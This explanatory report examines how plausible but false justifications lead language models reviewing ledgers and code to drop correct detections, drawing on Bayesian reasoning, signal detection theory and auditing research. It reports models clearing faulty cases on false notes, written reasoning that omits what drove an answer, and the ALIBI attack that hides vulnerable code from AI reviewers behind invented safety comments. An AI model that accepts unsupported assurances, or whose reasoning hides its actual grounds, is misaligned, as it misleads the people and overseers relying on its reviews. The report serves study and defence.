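# Why Plausible Justifications Make Language Models Drop Correct Suspicions

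## What does it mean for a justification to override a correct detection?

Language models now review ledgers, program code and datasets for errors and fraud. This material usually includes explanations, such as a clerk's note on an odd payment, a programmer's comment that an input is safe, or a finance director's account of why a reserve shrank. A true explanation can settle a doubt, but a false one can lead a model to clear a faulty case it would otherwise have flagged. Researchers have begun to measure how often that happens, in which models, and what prevents it.

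Suppose a manufacturer asks a language model to review a quarter's payments to suppliers. One supplier, a foundry, is due a single payment of $48,000 per quarter under its contract. The ledger shows two such payments, made three days apart in the last week of the quarter, and the model flags them as a possible double payment. The clerk who released the second payment has written beside it that a contract amendment brought the next instalment forward. The model writes that the amendment explains the timing, and it clears both payments without requesting the amendment, which is not in the file. In this example, no amendment exists, and the clerk paid one invoice twice.

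A second $48,000 where the contract allows only one is an anomaly, an observation that does not fit what we would expect if all were in order. The model's flag is a detection, a judgment that the case is faulty or suspicious, and here it is correct. The clerk's note is a justification because it offers an innocent reason for the anomaly. If the clerk had written only "checked, fine", the note would have been an assurance, a statement that something is in order or that somebody has checked it, with or without a reason. An untrue assurance is a false assurance. An override happens when a model gives up a correct detection because of a justification or assurance that does not warrant giving it up.

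Whether a case meets this definition depends partly on a fact the model doesn't have. If the amendment were real, the model could have written exactly the same words, and the two payments it cleared would have been sound. It would still have taken a shortcut, but it would not have overridden a correct detection. Experimenters therefore use cases whose right answer they already know, either because they planted the fault themselves or because someone has since found and fixed it.

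The harder part is deciding whether the justification warranted dropping the suspicion. The clerk's note lacks corroboration, meaning support from evidence that does not depend on the person who made the statement. A signed amendment, dated before the payment and naming the new due date, would have given the model good reason to drop its suspicion, even if the clerk had forged it skilfully. In that case the verdict would be wrong, but the evidence would have supported it, so "override" would be the wrong word. A justification can also warrant only part of a change in judgment. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, built audit cases in which management explains a shortfall with two items of equal size and the documents support only one. The model should then move its estimate only halfway to management's figure.

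The model could have held on to its detection without accusing the clerk of anything, by leaving the item open and asking for the amendment. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of audit tasks, auditors compared workpapers completed by AI agents with those completed by human auditors. One of the recurring errors they listed was the agents' reluctance to leave items open. The agents documented procedures with whatever information they had, even when required information was missing.

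### Context and written reasoning

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes one small piece of text at a time, and further training shapes what it writes into the answers of an assistant. The text it works from at a given moment is its context. In the supplier case, the context holds the manufacturer's instructions, the ledger, the contract terms, the clerk's note and whatever the model has written so far, all as one sequence of text. A bank record and a remark by the person who released the money can look much alike in that sequence, unless something marks the difference and the model uses the mark.

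In these experiments, nothing carries over from one run to the next unless the experimenter puts it back into the context. The experimenter can therefore give the same model the same ledger twice, once with the note and once without, and the first verdict won't affect the second. This isn't possible with a human auditor, who would remember the ledger.

Many current models also write out long, step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and the user may see only the answer. This reasoning is known as a chain of thought or "thinking tokens". Researchers call it faithful when it accurately reflects the factors that drove the output, and they have known for some years that it often is not. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, recounts work from 2023 in which features planted in a prompt swayed a model's answers, but the model did not mention them in its explanations. Young's own study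 looked at cases where models had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In just over half of them, words relating to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in roughly another eighth they appeared in neither.

Training can widen the gap. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety document for its Gemini 4 Argon model on a small training run that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. During that run, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

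If the model's reasoning about the foundry includes "the amendment explains the timing", that suggests the note changed the model's decision but doesn't prove it. The model may have been about to clear the payments anyway and merely cited the note as a reason. The note may also have affected the decision even if the reasoning never mentions it. Testing whether the note had an effect requires running the model again without it.

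### Four patterns in one story

The story of the foundry, as told so far, does not settle what the model did. At least four different events fit it.

The model may flag the payments in a run without the note and clear them in a separate run with it. The run with the note may then show no suspicion, since the detection appears only when the two runs are compared. This is an override in the strict sense if the note made the difference, but a single pair of runs cannot show that it did, because verdicts vary from run to run and shift with harmless changes of wording. Suppose a model flags each of 100 faulty payments with probability 0.7, whatever notes are attached. A run without notes flags about 70, and a run with notes clears about 21 of those. Counting these flips would give 21 overrides, although the notes had no effect and the flips are only regression to the mean. The run with notes also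 flags about 21 of the 30 payments that the first run missed, so the total stays at about 70.

Liu and Gao (2026) ran into this problem in *Trusting the Tool*. They had models audit C and C++ functions for security holes, changing only the notes attached to each function. When they sorted cases by the model's initial verdict, changes to the prompt that carried no information flipped verdicts at similar rates. They therefore mainly compared a false note with a true note about the same operation in the same function, and measured the shift over the whole set.

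In a retraction, the model reports the double payment to the company's controller, the controller replies that an amendment brought it forward, and the model withdraws the finding in the same conversation. This too is an override in the strict sense, and it is easier to see because the correct detection is in the transcript. Testing for it still requires a control, since a model may revise its answer merely because someone has asked it to look again. Wang had a partner, a colleague or the client's finance chief dispute a model's estimate, and added as a control a neutral message that only asks the model to confirm or revise. In Wang's basic messages, the challengers say they disagree but give no reason. The controller in the supplier case gives a reason, which may be harder to resist but which the model could also check.

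A model can also reach a correct finding in its reasoning and leave it out of its answer. For example, the written reasoning records two payments where one was due and no amendment on file, but the final report lists no exceptions. Santano (2026) names two versions of this in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*. In "reasoning reversal", the model reaches one conclusion in its reasoning and gives another in its answer. In "reasoning abandonment", it raises specific considerations in its reasoning and ignores them in its answer. Both are failures of consistency, which a reader can check from the transcript alone, whereas checking faithfulness takes a controlled experiment. An ignored finding is related to override but should not count as one without further evidence, because the clerk's note may not have caused it. The same loss could occur in a file with no note, for instance when a model compresses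 long reasoning into a very short answer.

A model that writes about an anomalous event has not necessarily detected that something is wrong. For example, it could write a paragraph about the second payment without judging it to be a problem. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, studies three small models whose tool calls occasionally failed, and treats whether a model recognizes an event as anomalous as a separate question from how much it writes about the event.

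Last, the model may never have checked the justification. Suppose the clerk's note adds that accounts payable has matched the payment to the amendment. The model has access to the contracts folder but does not open it, because according to the note the matching is already done. Liu and Gao describe this in code audits, where a model looks for a safety check when told it is missing, but a claim that the check is present "ends the search". They offer this as an interpretation of the models' answers that fits their data, and say they have not demonstrated the mechanism.

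The clerk's assurance can change the verdict by leading the model to skip a check. The model then clears the payment without opening the folder. If it had opened the folder, it would have found no amendment and flagged the payment. But a model that looks at everything and sees that the amendment is missing can also clear the payment, because it gives the clerk's word too much weight. The verdicts alone don't show which of these happened, and an instruction to open the folder would help only in the first case.

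### Neighboring failures

Override differs from sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the person it is talking to. Sycophancy comes partly from training on human preferences, which, as Wang notes, reward agreement with the user. In the supplier case, the clerk is a third party whose words are in the file. The model is talking to whoever ordered the review, and that person has expressed no view. If they had written "these look fine to me, do you agree?" and the model had gone along, that would be sycophancy. When the controller both runs the conversation and supplies the excuse, a retraction may be override, sycophancy, or both.

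There is some evidence that deferring to a source and deferring to a user are distinct behaviors. Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared wrong answers attributed to a verified source with the same wrong answers asserted by the user, and found that altering a model's internal activity could suppress one kind of compliance much more than the other. A model that has learned to resist its user's wrong claims may therefore still accept a confidently worded note in a file.

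Researchers also study conflicts between the context and what a model memorized in training, as when a document gives the wrong date for a famous battle. The foundry's contract is different because no model has memorized whether this manufacturer amended it. The note can conflict only with other evidence in the file, or with the absence of evidence, so advice to trust well-established knowledge over a dubious document would not help.

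The clerk's note also differs from prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides a malicious instruction, such as "ignore your instructions and approve everything", where a model will read it. The note contains no command, only a claim that the clerk may believe. A filter that removes commands from documents would rightly let it through, since true notes of the same form are useful. The distinction is less clear when an attacker writes false assurances on purpose. Liu and Gao cite an attack called ALIBI, which hides vulnerable code from automated reviewers behind comments with invented safety claims. The attacker's motive is hostile, but the comments still mislead the model by making false claims about the code.

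Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, draws these same three boundaries in a case much like the supplier's. A sales representative tells a customer on a recorded call that an order fits the budget and that installation takes a day. The company's records show that the order is $1,400 over budget and that installation takes three days. A model that reads only the call transcript clears the deal. Balakavi calls the representative an "incentive-misaligned witness", meaning someone whose testimony is in the model's context and who gains if the model believes it.

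This does not yet meet the definition of an override above, though, because the model never had the price list and could at most have left the budget question open. Balakavi also concedes that the design does not prove that the representative's words caused the verdict, since removing them would change other things about the transcript too.

### Why auditing is the comparison

Auditors have long faced this problem. When they find a figure that does not fit, the person best placed to explain it is often the person who produced it. Most odd figures have innocent causes that management usually knows, so auditors cannot ignore the explanation, but they cannot simply accept it. As Wang summarizes them, auditing standards hold that inquiry alone does not provide sufficient evidence and that auditors should corroborate management's answers. A client's unsupported disagreement is an opinion, not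 audit evidence. These rules reflect the duty of professional skepticism, which is to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically.

Unlike a general-knowledge quiz, auditing gives researchers who study language models a written standard, older than the models, for when an explanation should change a verdict. It also gives them several decades of experiments on how people behave when they are supposed to follow that standard. The comparison between auditors and models is limited, because an auditor who doubts the foundry can telephone it. A model can do something similar only if its scaffold (the prompts, tools and code that people arrange around it) lets it request documents or question someone other than the clerk. A model that has only the file can still decline to clear the payment.

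## How far should an explanation move a careful reasoner?

The clerk's note in the foundry's file deserves some weight, and Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, fixes how much. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that an account is faulty, so a ratio above one raises suspicion and a ratio below one lowers it. Fenton, Berger and colleagues warn in *When 'neutral' evidence still has probative value* that this reading has limits, but it works here because every account is either faulty or sound.

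### The foundry's account in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of supplier accounts like the foundry's contain a misstatement, meaning a wrong figure in the company's books. The odds of misstatement are 1 to 19. Suppose also that an extra payment like the second $48,000 appears in 60% of misstated accounts and 10% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. Finding such a payment raises the odds to 6 to 19, a probability of 24%.

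Now the reviewer reads the clerk's note. People who have to explain an odd payment can nearly always do so plausibly. If they do so with probability 0.95 when the account is sound and 0.90 when it is misstated, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and suspicion falls from 24% to 23%. The lack of a plausible explanation would have been more informative. It occurs in 10% of misstated cases and 5% of sound ones, so it would have raised suspicion to 39%.

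A signed amendment is another matter. Suppose one is on file in 90% of the sound cases and 10% of the misstated ones, whatever the clerk wrote. If the reviewer finds it, suspicion drops to about 3%. If the reviewer looks and it is missing, suspicion climbs to about 73%. The same steps, for 10,000 accounts and with rounding:

| Accounts remaining | Misstated | Sound | Share misstated |
|---|---|---|---|
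| All accounts | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| With an extra payment | 300 | 950 | 24% |
| And a plausible explanation | 270 | 902 | 23% |
| And the amendment on file | 27 | 812 | 3% |
| Or the amendment missing | 243 | 90 | 73% |

On these figures, the note should lower suspicion by only one point. A model that flags the payments without the note but clears them with it has given the note far too much weight, unless its suspicion was already within a point of the threshold for flagging.

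Someone could dispute the 0.90. If only half of the people behind a misstatement could produce a plausible explanation, the note would cut suspicion to 14%. So the weight of an explanation depends mostly on how easily a person could have given it if something were wrong, and very little on how well it reads.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real ledger, so Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask the model for them. They ask for its belief in an outcome before the evidence, the probability of the evidence if the outcome holds and if it does not, and its belief afterwards. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the final belief that the earlier answers imply. Answers of 24%, 0.90 and 0.95 about the foundry would imply a final belief of 23%, so a final answer of 5% would be inconsistent with them. The method tests only coherence, so a model that put the chance of a clerk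 writing a false note at zero would pass while clearing every double payment.

Atwell and colleagues also count a user's opinion as evidence that a rational reader may take into account. They therefore measure sycophancy as how much further a model's answer moves when an opinion comes from the user than when the same opinion comes from an unnamed third party. If a model normally updates too little, this extra movement can bring its answer closer to the Bayesian one, but for the wrong reason.

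In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) likewise use Bayes' rule to judge whether an update was warranted, without assuming that models follow it. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports that caution. Its prompts stated a base rate, the equivalent of the 5% above. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, shifted their judgments by only 6% to 51% of the benchmark amount. The post-trained versions of two models, Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2, shifted theirs by more than the benchmark amount.

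### Explaining away

The amendment lowers suspicion so much because it is another possible cause of the second payment. In *Bayesian Networks*, Pearl and Russell illustrate this pattern, which they call "explaining away", with a wet pavement. Either rain or a sprinkler could have wet it, so seeing that it is wet makes both more likely. If an observer then sees that the sprinkler is on, rain becomes less likely again, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

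Suspicion need not fall to zero, since it can rain while a sprinkler is running. The manufacturer could have both a genuine amendment and a clerk who paid an invoice twice. Confirming one cause can even raise belief in another, as Wellman and Henrion (1993) note in *Explaining 'explaining away'*. For example, a payment without an invoice might seldom leave the bank unless a clerk enters it and a supervisor approves it unread. If such a payment has gone out, proof that the clerk entered it makes the unread approval more likely.

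The clerk's note, however, is closer to a neighbor's remark that the sprinkler was on than to the sprinkler itself. The remark makes rain less likely only to the extent that it makes the sprinkler more likely. If the neighbor would have said the same thing whether or not it had rained, the remark provides almost no information.

Lagnado, Fenton and Neil, in *Legal idioms*, formalize this by treating a witness's report as an effect that may be caused by the reported fact or by the witness's unreliability. In their example, a robbed minicab driver identifies a suspect. Before the identification, there was a 1% chance that the suspect was the robber and an 80% chance that the driver was a reliable witness. A reliable witness identifies the suspect only if he is guilty, while an unreliable one does so half the time whether or not he is guilty. After the identification, the probability of guilt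 is 8.3% and the probability that the driver is reliable has dropped to 7.4%, so error explains the report better than guilt does.

An explanation should overcome suspicion when people would seldom have given it in a faulty case. This can happen when the source is disinterested. The clerk has a reason to write the note whether or not an amendment exists, but the lawyer who keeps the company's contracts might have no stake in the answer. If she confirmed an amendment in 90% of sound cases and 5% of misstated ones, her word alone would reduce suspicion from 23% to below 2%. It would not do so if she were repeating what the clerk had told her, which is why auditing standards ask for corroboration. A disinterested source can also be wrong. Lagnado and colleagues separate a witness's honesty from the ability to observe and from freedom from bias, and an honest lawyer may be thinking of another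 supplier's contract.

How specific the explanation is also matters. If a note cites a signed amendment, the reviewer can look for that document. If it cites only "timing differences", the reviewer has hardly anything specific to check. Suppose the best document to look for after such a vague note exists in 50% of sound cases and 40% of misstated ones. Finding it would lower suspicion only to 19%, and failing to find it would raise suspicion only to 26%. A clerk who cites an amendment runs a greater risk of being contradicted, so finding the amendment should earn that clerk more trust than the vague clerk would earn if the reviewer found a supporting document.

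The document must also be hard to fake. If a forged amendment were on file in 60% of misstated cases, finding an amendment would lower suspicion to 17% instead of 3%. A copy from the foundry's own files, dated before the payment, would be harder for the clerk to fake.

An explanation that proves false can justify more suspicion than there was before it was offered. Lagnado and colleagues consider a suspect whose grandmother gives him an alibi. If she knows whether he is guilty and would be more likely to lie for him if he were, catching her in a lie is evidence of his guilt. If she doesn't know, her lie is not evidence either way. In their experiment, 44 people rated the suspect's guilt before the alibi, after it, and after the prosecution had discredited it. When the grandmother seemed merely confused about the date, ratings returned to their starting level. When a train ticket suggested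 that she had been away that night, ratings ended up higher than before the alibi. The sample was small, but Lagnado and colleagues report similar findings from larger ones. The same distinction applies to a missing amendment, because the clerk may have invented it or may have confused the foundry with another supplier.

### Persuasion by interpretation

The clerk's note offers a way to read two payments that the reviewer can already see, and adds no new record to the file. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, built an economic theory of this kind of persuasion, in which a persuader cannot change the data but can propose an interpretation, and the audience adopts whichever available interpretation makes the data most probable.

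Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If one rate governs all five startups, the chance that the sixth succeeds is 57%. The persuader proposes that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count, which raises the forecast to 80%. This story also fits the record better, giving it a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under a single rate. The investor adopts the story, although it is false in the example.

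Schwartzstein and Sunderam's investor ignores how probable such a change was to begin with. The story makes the record five times as probable, so the likelihood ratio in the odds form of Bayes' rule is 5. If the investor had initially given the change one chance in ten, the odds would have risen from 1:9 to 5:9. The story would still have only a 36% probability, and the forecast would be about 65%. The investor also makes no allowance for the persuader having chosen the turning point after seeing the results.

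An explanation that fits is also easy to find in the foundry's case. The second payment would be entirely expected if an amendment had brought the instalment forward, or if the clerk had paid the same invoice twice. A reviewer who asks only whether the note accounts for the payment will answer yes without having compared it with any other explanation.

The theory limits what a persuader can get an audience to believe. Suppose an investor believes that 20% of mutual funds are good, and that high past returns occur in 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones. A fund with high returns then has a 43% chance of being good, and the investor wants at least 50% before buying. If a broker claims that only good funds have high returns, the investor will reject the claim because it fits the data worse than the investor's own view. It implies that high returns occur at most 20% of the time, compared with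 35% on the investor's view. The broker does better to concede that some bad funds also have high returns. The most favorable version that the investor will accept puts the chance at 57%, and the investor buys. An audience will reject a bold explanation that fits the data worse than their own. An explanation that makes the data look ordinary, such as "The amendment brought it forward", can persuade them.

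More data doesn't necessarily protect the audience, because a longer record contains more points at which a persuader can say that things changed. Data helps when it can be interpreted in only one way. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) identifies a similar limit for causal stories, in that a deceiver cannot reverse the direction of a causal link if the audience's data already establish it. For the foundry, the contract file could settle what further months of payments could not.

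These results are theoretical and rest on two strong assumptions, that the audience cannot think up interpretations of its own and that it ignores the persuader's motives. Schwartzstein and Sunderam defend the second assumption with evidence that people underreact to such motives, and they find that their main results hold when the audience is more skeptical. Language models can produce rival explanations when asked, but experiments are needed to test whether they do so unprompted while reviewing a ledger.

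### Discrimination and willingness to flag

A reviewer may judge a single account correctly by luck, so its performance is measured over many accounts with two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty accounts it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound accounts it flags. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 when the files contain no notes. If adding reassuring notes lowers its hit rate to 0.69, it misses 21 more of every 100 faulty accounts.

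That drop has two quite different possible causes, and signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates them. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set it out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, a judge forms some degree of suspicion about each case and flags the case if the suspicion exceeds a threshold, the criterion. Faulty cases arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). It measures discrimination, how well the judge tells faulty cases from sound ones. A second quantity, c, measures where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A higher c means less willingness to flag. Both follow from the two rates:

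d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. The model without notes therefore has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56. What the notes did to it depends on the false-alarm rate:

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
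| Without notes | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Reassured, false alarms fall | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.55 | 0.78 |
| Reassured, false alarms unchanged | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.78 | 0.39 |

If false alarms fell to 0.02, the model can still tell the accounts apart about as well as before. It only demands more suspicion before it flags anything. If they stayed at 0.10, it has lost discrimination: the notes made faulty accounts look more like sound ones. (Its c rises as well, because the midpoint between the two groups has moved.)

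The two reassured models therefore need different remedies. Telling the first to flag more readily could restore its hit rate to 0.90 while it flags about 10% of sound accounts. The second could reach 0.90 only by flagging 31% of them. Stanislaw and Todorov mention a similar problem in factories, where inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because the inspectors become less willing to reject items, so remedies aimed at failing perception would not have worked.

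A judge that is less willing to raise flags is not always worse. Among 1,000 accounts of which 50 are misstated, the model without notes raises 140 flags, 45 of them correct. With a false-alarm rate of 0.02, it raises about 54, 34 or 35 of them correct. A company with few people to follow up flags might prefer the shorter list, even though it misses about ten more misstatements.

An experiment that uses only faulty cases cannot distinguish these outcomes. This problem arose in misinformation research on Bad News, an online game that teaches players the tricks of fake news. In the first evaluation, players rated fake headlines as less reliable after the game, so it appeared to work. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) describe how two of them reanalyzed the available data with true headlines included. They found that in all but two cases the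 game had made players more skeptical of everything without making them better at telling true from fake. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, the reanalysis of one earlier study included three true tweets that the original researchers had shown to participants but left out of their report.

One of the two exceptions, a study of 1,002 people in India, used different headlines before and after the game but did not swap the sets between participants. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated it with 150 Indian participants, swapped the sets, and found no clear change in discrimination or bias. A few other studies show small gains in discrimination, so the game may be of some use, but ratings of fake headlines alone cannot show whether it improves discrimination.

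Language models show a similar split. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts and counted a refusal as a flag. Instructions to refuse unsafe requests made every model more willing to refuse than instructions to answer directly did. Effects on d′ varied in direction from model to model. The raw gaps were similar: 0.25 in c between those two kinds of instruction, and 0.21 in d′ between instructions to answer directly and instructions to rely on evidence. The case for an effect on willingness to refuse is stronger because that effect was consistent across models.

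A model's resistance to claims in its context can be misleading in the same way. Shapira and colleagues had either a user or an apparently reliable source endorse an answer that differed from the model's own. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the endorsed answer was right. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it followed the reliable source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's resistance therefore led it to keep some wrong answers, even though the user results alone make it look much harder to fool than Sonnet 5.

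Measuring override therefore requires sound cases as well as faulty ones, with similar notes in both. In the foundry example, an experimenter could write the same note into every file but supply a real amendment in only half of them. A model that used the amendments well would keep its hit rate at 0.90 while its false-alarm rate fell, perhaps to 0.02, which would raise its d′ to 3.34. A model that relied on the notes alone would flag fewer files in both halves.

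It helps to ask the model how suspicious it is as well as for a verdict, because the formula for d′ assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in faulty and sound cases, and yes-or-no verdicts cannot test that assumption. The stated probabilities also need to be tested, since *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that good calibration does not guarantee discrimination. A model that gave every account a 5% chance of being misstated would be perfectly calibrated if 5% were misstated, but it could not tell those accounts from the sound ones. The experimenter also needs many sound accounts, because with only 100, three more false alarms would lower d′ from 2.55 to 2.14 for the model with a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02.

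## What do management's explanations do to human auditors?

Auditors often hear explanations like the clerk's during analytical procedures, in which they compare a company's figures with what those figures should be. The auditor first forms an expectation. The foundry's contract calls for one $48,000 payment per quarter, so the manufacturer should pay $192,000 a year. The auditor then compares this with the $240,000 in the ledger and decides whether the gap is large enough to matter. If it is, the auditor asks management what caused it and judges the answer. Most expectations are less exact than this one. *Eliminating biases that jeopardize audit quality* (Brewster, Butler and Watkins, Journal of Accountancy, 2019) gives the example of a fast-food chain, whose gross profit depends on the price of beef.

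Management's explanation affects how much testing auditors do. An unexplained gap suggests a higher risk of error and calls for more detailed tests, but if an explanation satisfies the auditor, there may be no detailed tests. Luippold (2009), in *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, notes that auditors sometimes check accruals, such as pay that a company owes its staff at year-end, using only analytical procedures. If they accept a false explanation at that stage, no later test may catch the error. Auditors also find this work difficult, and in many of the earlier experiments Luippold reviews, they detected fewer than half of the errors.

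### Plausible explanations and visible motives

In 2013, Messier, Simon and Smith reviewed two decades of experiments on analytical procedures. According to the Journal of Accountancy's summary, they found that even experienced auditors fail to seek additional evidence when a client's explanation seems plausible. Auditors are also likely to give the explanation too much weight compared with other evidence.

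Glover, Jiambalvo and Kennedy tested how auditors respond when management's explanation has little support. In their experiment, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 6* (2001), 67 practicing auditors planned the audit of a hypothetical client whose figures showed a large, unexpected fluctuation. Management's explanation had either extensive or minimal corroboration, and management had either a strong or a weak incentive to misstate the results. When corroboration was minimal, 25% of the auditors revised their plans if management had no explicit incentive, and 56% increased their planned tests if it had one.

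With about 17 auditors in each condition, the difference is roughly five people, although it went in the direction the researchers had predicted. Both figures are also low. More than 40% of the auditors added no tests, even though the explanation was nearly unsupported and management stood to gain from a misstatement.

It is reasonable for auditors to be more suspicious when a company has a motive to misstate its results. Such companies probably do so more often, and their managers have more reason to prepare a false explanation. But the absence of a motive doesn't corroborate an explanation. The auditors who didn't change their plans gave the explanation more weight than it deserved, unless they thought the existing tests would catch an error.

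Anderson, Kadous and Koonce, in *The role of incentives to manage earnings and quantification in auditors' evaluations*, gave 113 experienced auditors an innocent explanation for an unexpected change in revenue. They varied whether management put the explanation into numbers and how strong management's incentive was to manage earnings, which means steering reported profit toward a desired figure. The incentive affected how persuasive the explanation was but the numbers did not, although the researchers had expected the two factors to work jointly. The auditors may have been right not to be swayed by the numbers, since a manager can attach a figure to a false explanation too. According to Luippold's account of the study, when the incentive was strong, auditors were less likely to believe the explanation and more inclined to think that the financial statements were in error.

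Auditors also respond to the size of a problem. In two experiments by Ng (2007), which Luippold summarizes, auditors decided whether to record a correction or waive it. They were consistently likely to record it when the amount was material, meaning large enough to matter to someone relying on the financial statements, and not very likely to when it was immaterial. The auditors already knew about the errors, so the experiments do not show that a large anomaly makes auditors harder to persuade.

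Sometimes the misleading explanation is a description of the whole company. In a 1991 study by Johnson and colleagues, also in Luippold's review, six audit partners examined the file of a company that had fraudulently overstated its income. The file described the company as high-growth, which would explain the higher income. Only two of the six, both of whom had audited in that industry, realized that the company was not growing and its income was overstated. Six people are far too few to reliably estimate how often auditors detect such fraud, but the case resembles the persuasion by interpretation that Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe.

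A false explanation can also change what an auditor remembers. Brewster (2016) found that auditors without a well-developed understanding of a client could absorb the client's lies by listening carefully. According to the Journal of Accountancy, when he later asked them to recall the information, they recalled the lies instead of the accurate facts they had already worked out themselves. This is close to an override in the strict sense, because the auditors had the correct information before they heard the explanation.

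### Excuses for misstatements that auditors have found

An auditor who finds a misstatement still has to judge whether it was a mistake or deliberate. A deliberate misstatement is a much stronger reason than a mistake to doubt other figures and answers from the same people. The auditor usually asks management what happened, which gives a dishonest manager a second chance to mislead the auditor.

Hamilton, Smith and Carlisle (2024), in *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements*, ran two experiments, one on the explanations managers choose and the other on how auditors receive them. They distinguish excuses, which make a misstatement look unintentional, from justifications, which defend it as appropriate. (This report has so far used "justification" more broadly, to include excuses.) They also distinguish fraud by omission, such as leaving information out of a source document, from active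 misrepresentation, such as supplying misleading information.

Suppose the clerk paid the foundry twice on purpose, and the auditor has established the double payment but not the intent. If the clerk left the invoice number off the second payment record so that the accounting software could not match it to the first, "I forgot to enter it" explains the missing number. That excuse would explain very little if the clerk had entered an invented number. A justification in the narrow sense would defend the payment itself, for example by saying that the foundry was short of cash and that paying it early protected the manufacturer's supplies.

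The version of *Explaining Away Intentional Misstatements* presented at a 2020 conference involved 58 financial reporting managers and 108 professional auditors. The managers believed an omission would be easier to explain away than a misrepresentation, but only if they used an excuse. Most therefore chose an excuse over a justification when they had to explain an intentional omission.

When a misstatement came to light during an audit, the auditors found the same kind of excuse more believable if the misstatement involved an omission than if it involved active misrepresentation. In the published version, Hamilton and colleagues report that excuses reduced auditors' skepticism, particularly toward omissions. Auditors were therefore most inclined to believe the combination that managers preferred for concealing fraud, an omission with an excuse.

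Omissions can also make auditors less skeptical, even without an excuse. Hamilton (2020), in *Error or Fraud?*, found that auditors were less skeptical of a missing transaction than of one recorded wrongly, and less skeptical when management left information out of a document than when it misrepresented something there. Managers chose to leave critical information out of supporting documents rather than provide misleading information. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, they preferred omission because they believed it made fraud look less intentional.

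The auditors' leniency has a reasonable basis, since people do forget things. Suppose 10% of misstatements are deliberate, and that 80% of the honest ones and 40% of the deliberate ones are omissions. Learning that a misstatement is an omission then lowers the probability that it is deliberate from 10% to about 5%. But if dishonest managers know this and also use omission 80% of the time, the probability stays at 10%, and "I forgot" is about as uninformative as the clerk's note was. Auditors who learned their leniency from honest mistakes will therefore be too lenient with managers who choose omissions because they look honest.

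In this situation, the auditor still recognizes the error but gives up, or never forms, the suspicion that somebody caused it deliberately. The manufacturer may recover its $48,000, but nobody examines the clerk's other payments. This would count as a success in an experiment that measures only whether auditors find the wrong figure.

The comparison between omission and misrepresentation doesn't show how well auditors tell honest excuses from dishonest ones. Measuring that would require testing auditors on managers who had really forgotten as well as managers who were lying. Auditors may also doubt an excuse and still be reluctant to call the misstatement fraud. *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (2016) predicts that auditors learn to avoid false positives about fraud. An auditor who has learned this would need more suspicion before accusing anyone,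 even if their ability to tell honest excuses from dishonest ones hadn't changed.

### Confident and difficult managers

A manager can make an explanation more persuasive without adding any information. Aghazadeh (2012), in *Expressed Confidence and Skepticism*, gave 68 senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms a case about a technology company whose inventory might have become obsolete. A competitor was selling a more advanced product for less. The company's controller defended the inventory's recorded value by citing the company's established reputation and wider choice of colors. All the auditors read the same facts, but the controller said "I suppose it's" in some versions and "I'm absolutely certain it's" in others.

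Aghazadeh also varied whether the company was strong or weak. At the strong company, the audit committee reviewed matters in detail, employees were competent, and management was not very concerned about meeting analysts' forecasts. At the weak company, the committee reviewed matters only at a high level, posts were hard to fill with qualified people, and management was strongly concerned about meeting the forecasts.

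Aghazadeh found that a controller's confidence made auditors rely more on the controller at a weak company but made no difference at a strong one. One reading of the auditing standards predicts instead that auditors will take confidence as a sign of deception at a weak company and as a sign of reliability at a strong one. Confidence also made no difference when the same auditors read a blogger's restaurant review, so they did not simply trust confident people everywhere.

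Amble (2015), in *Pulling the wool over the auditors' eyes*, reports the same pattern from work by Jennifer Joe and colleagues with 67 senior auditors. The confident statements led auditors to rely more on managers' explanations and to plan fewer and less reliable tests, but only at high-risk companies. The design and phrases match Aghazadeh's so closely that the two accounts should not count as independent confirmation. Aghazadeh and Joe (2022) later published on the question together in *Auditors' response to management confidence and misstatement risk*.

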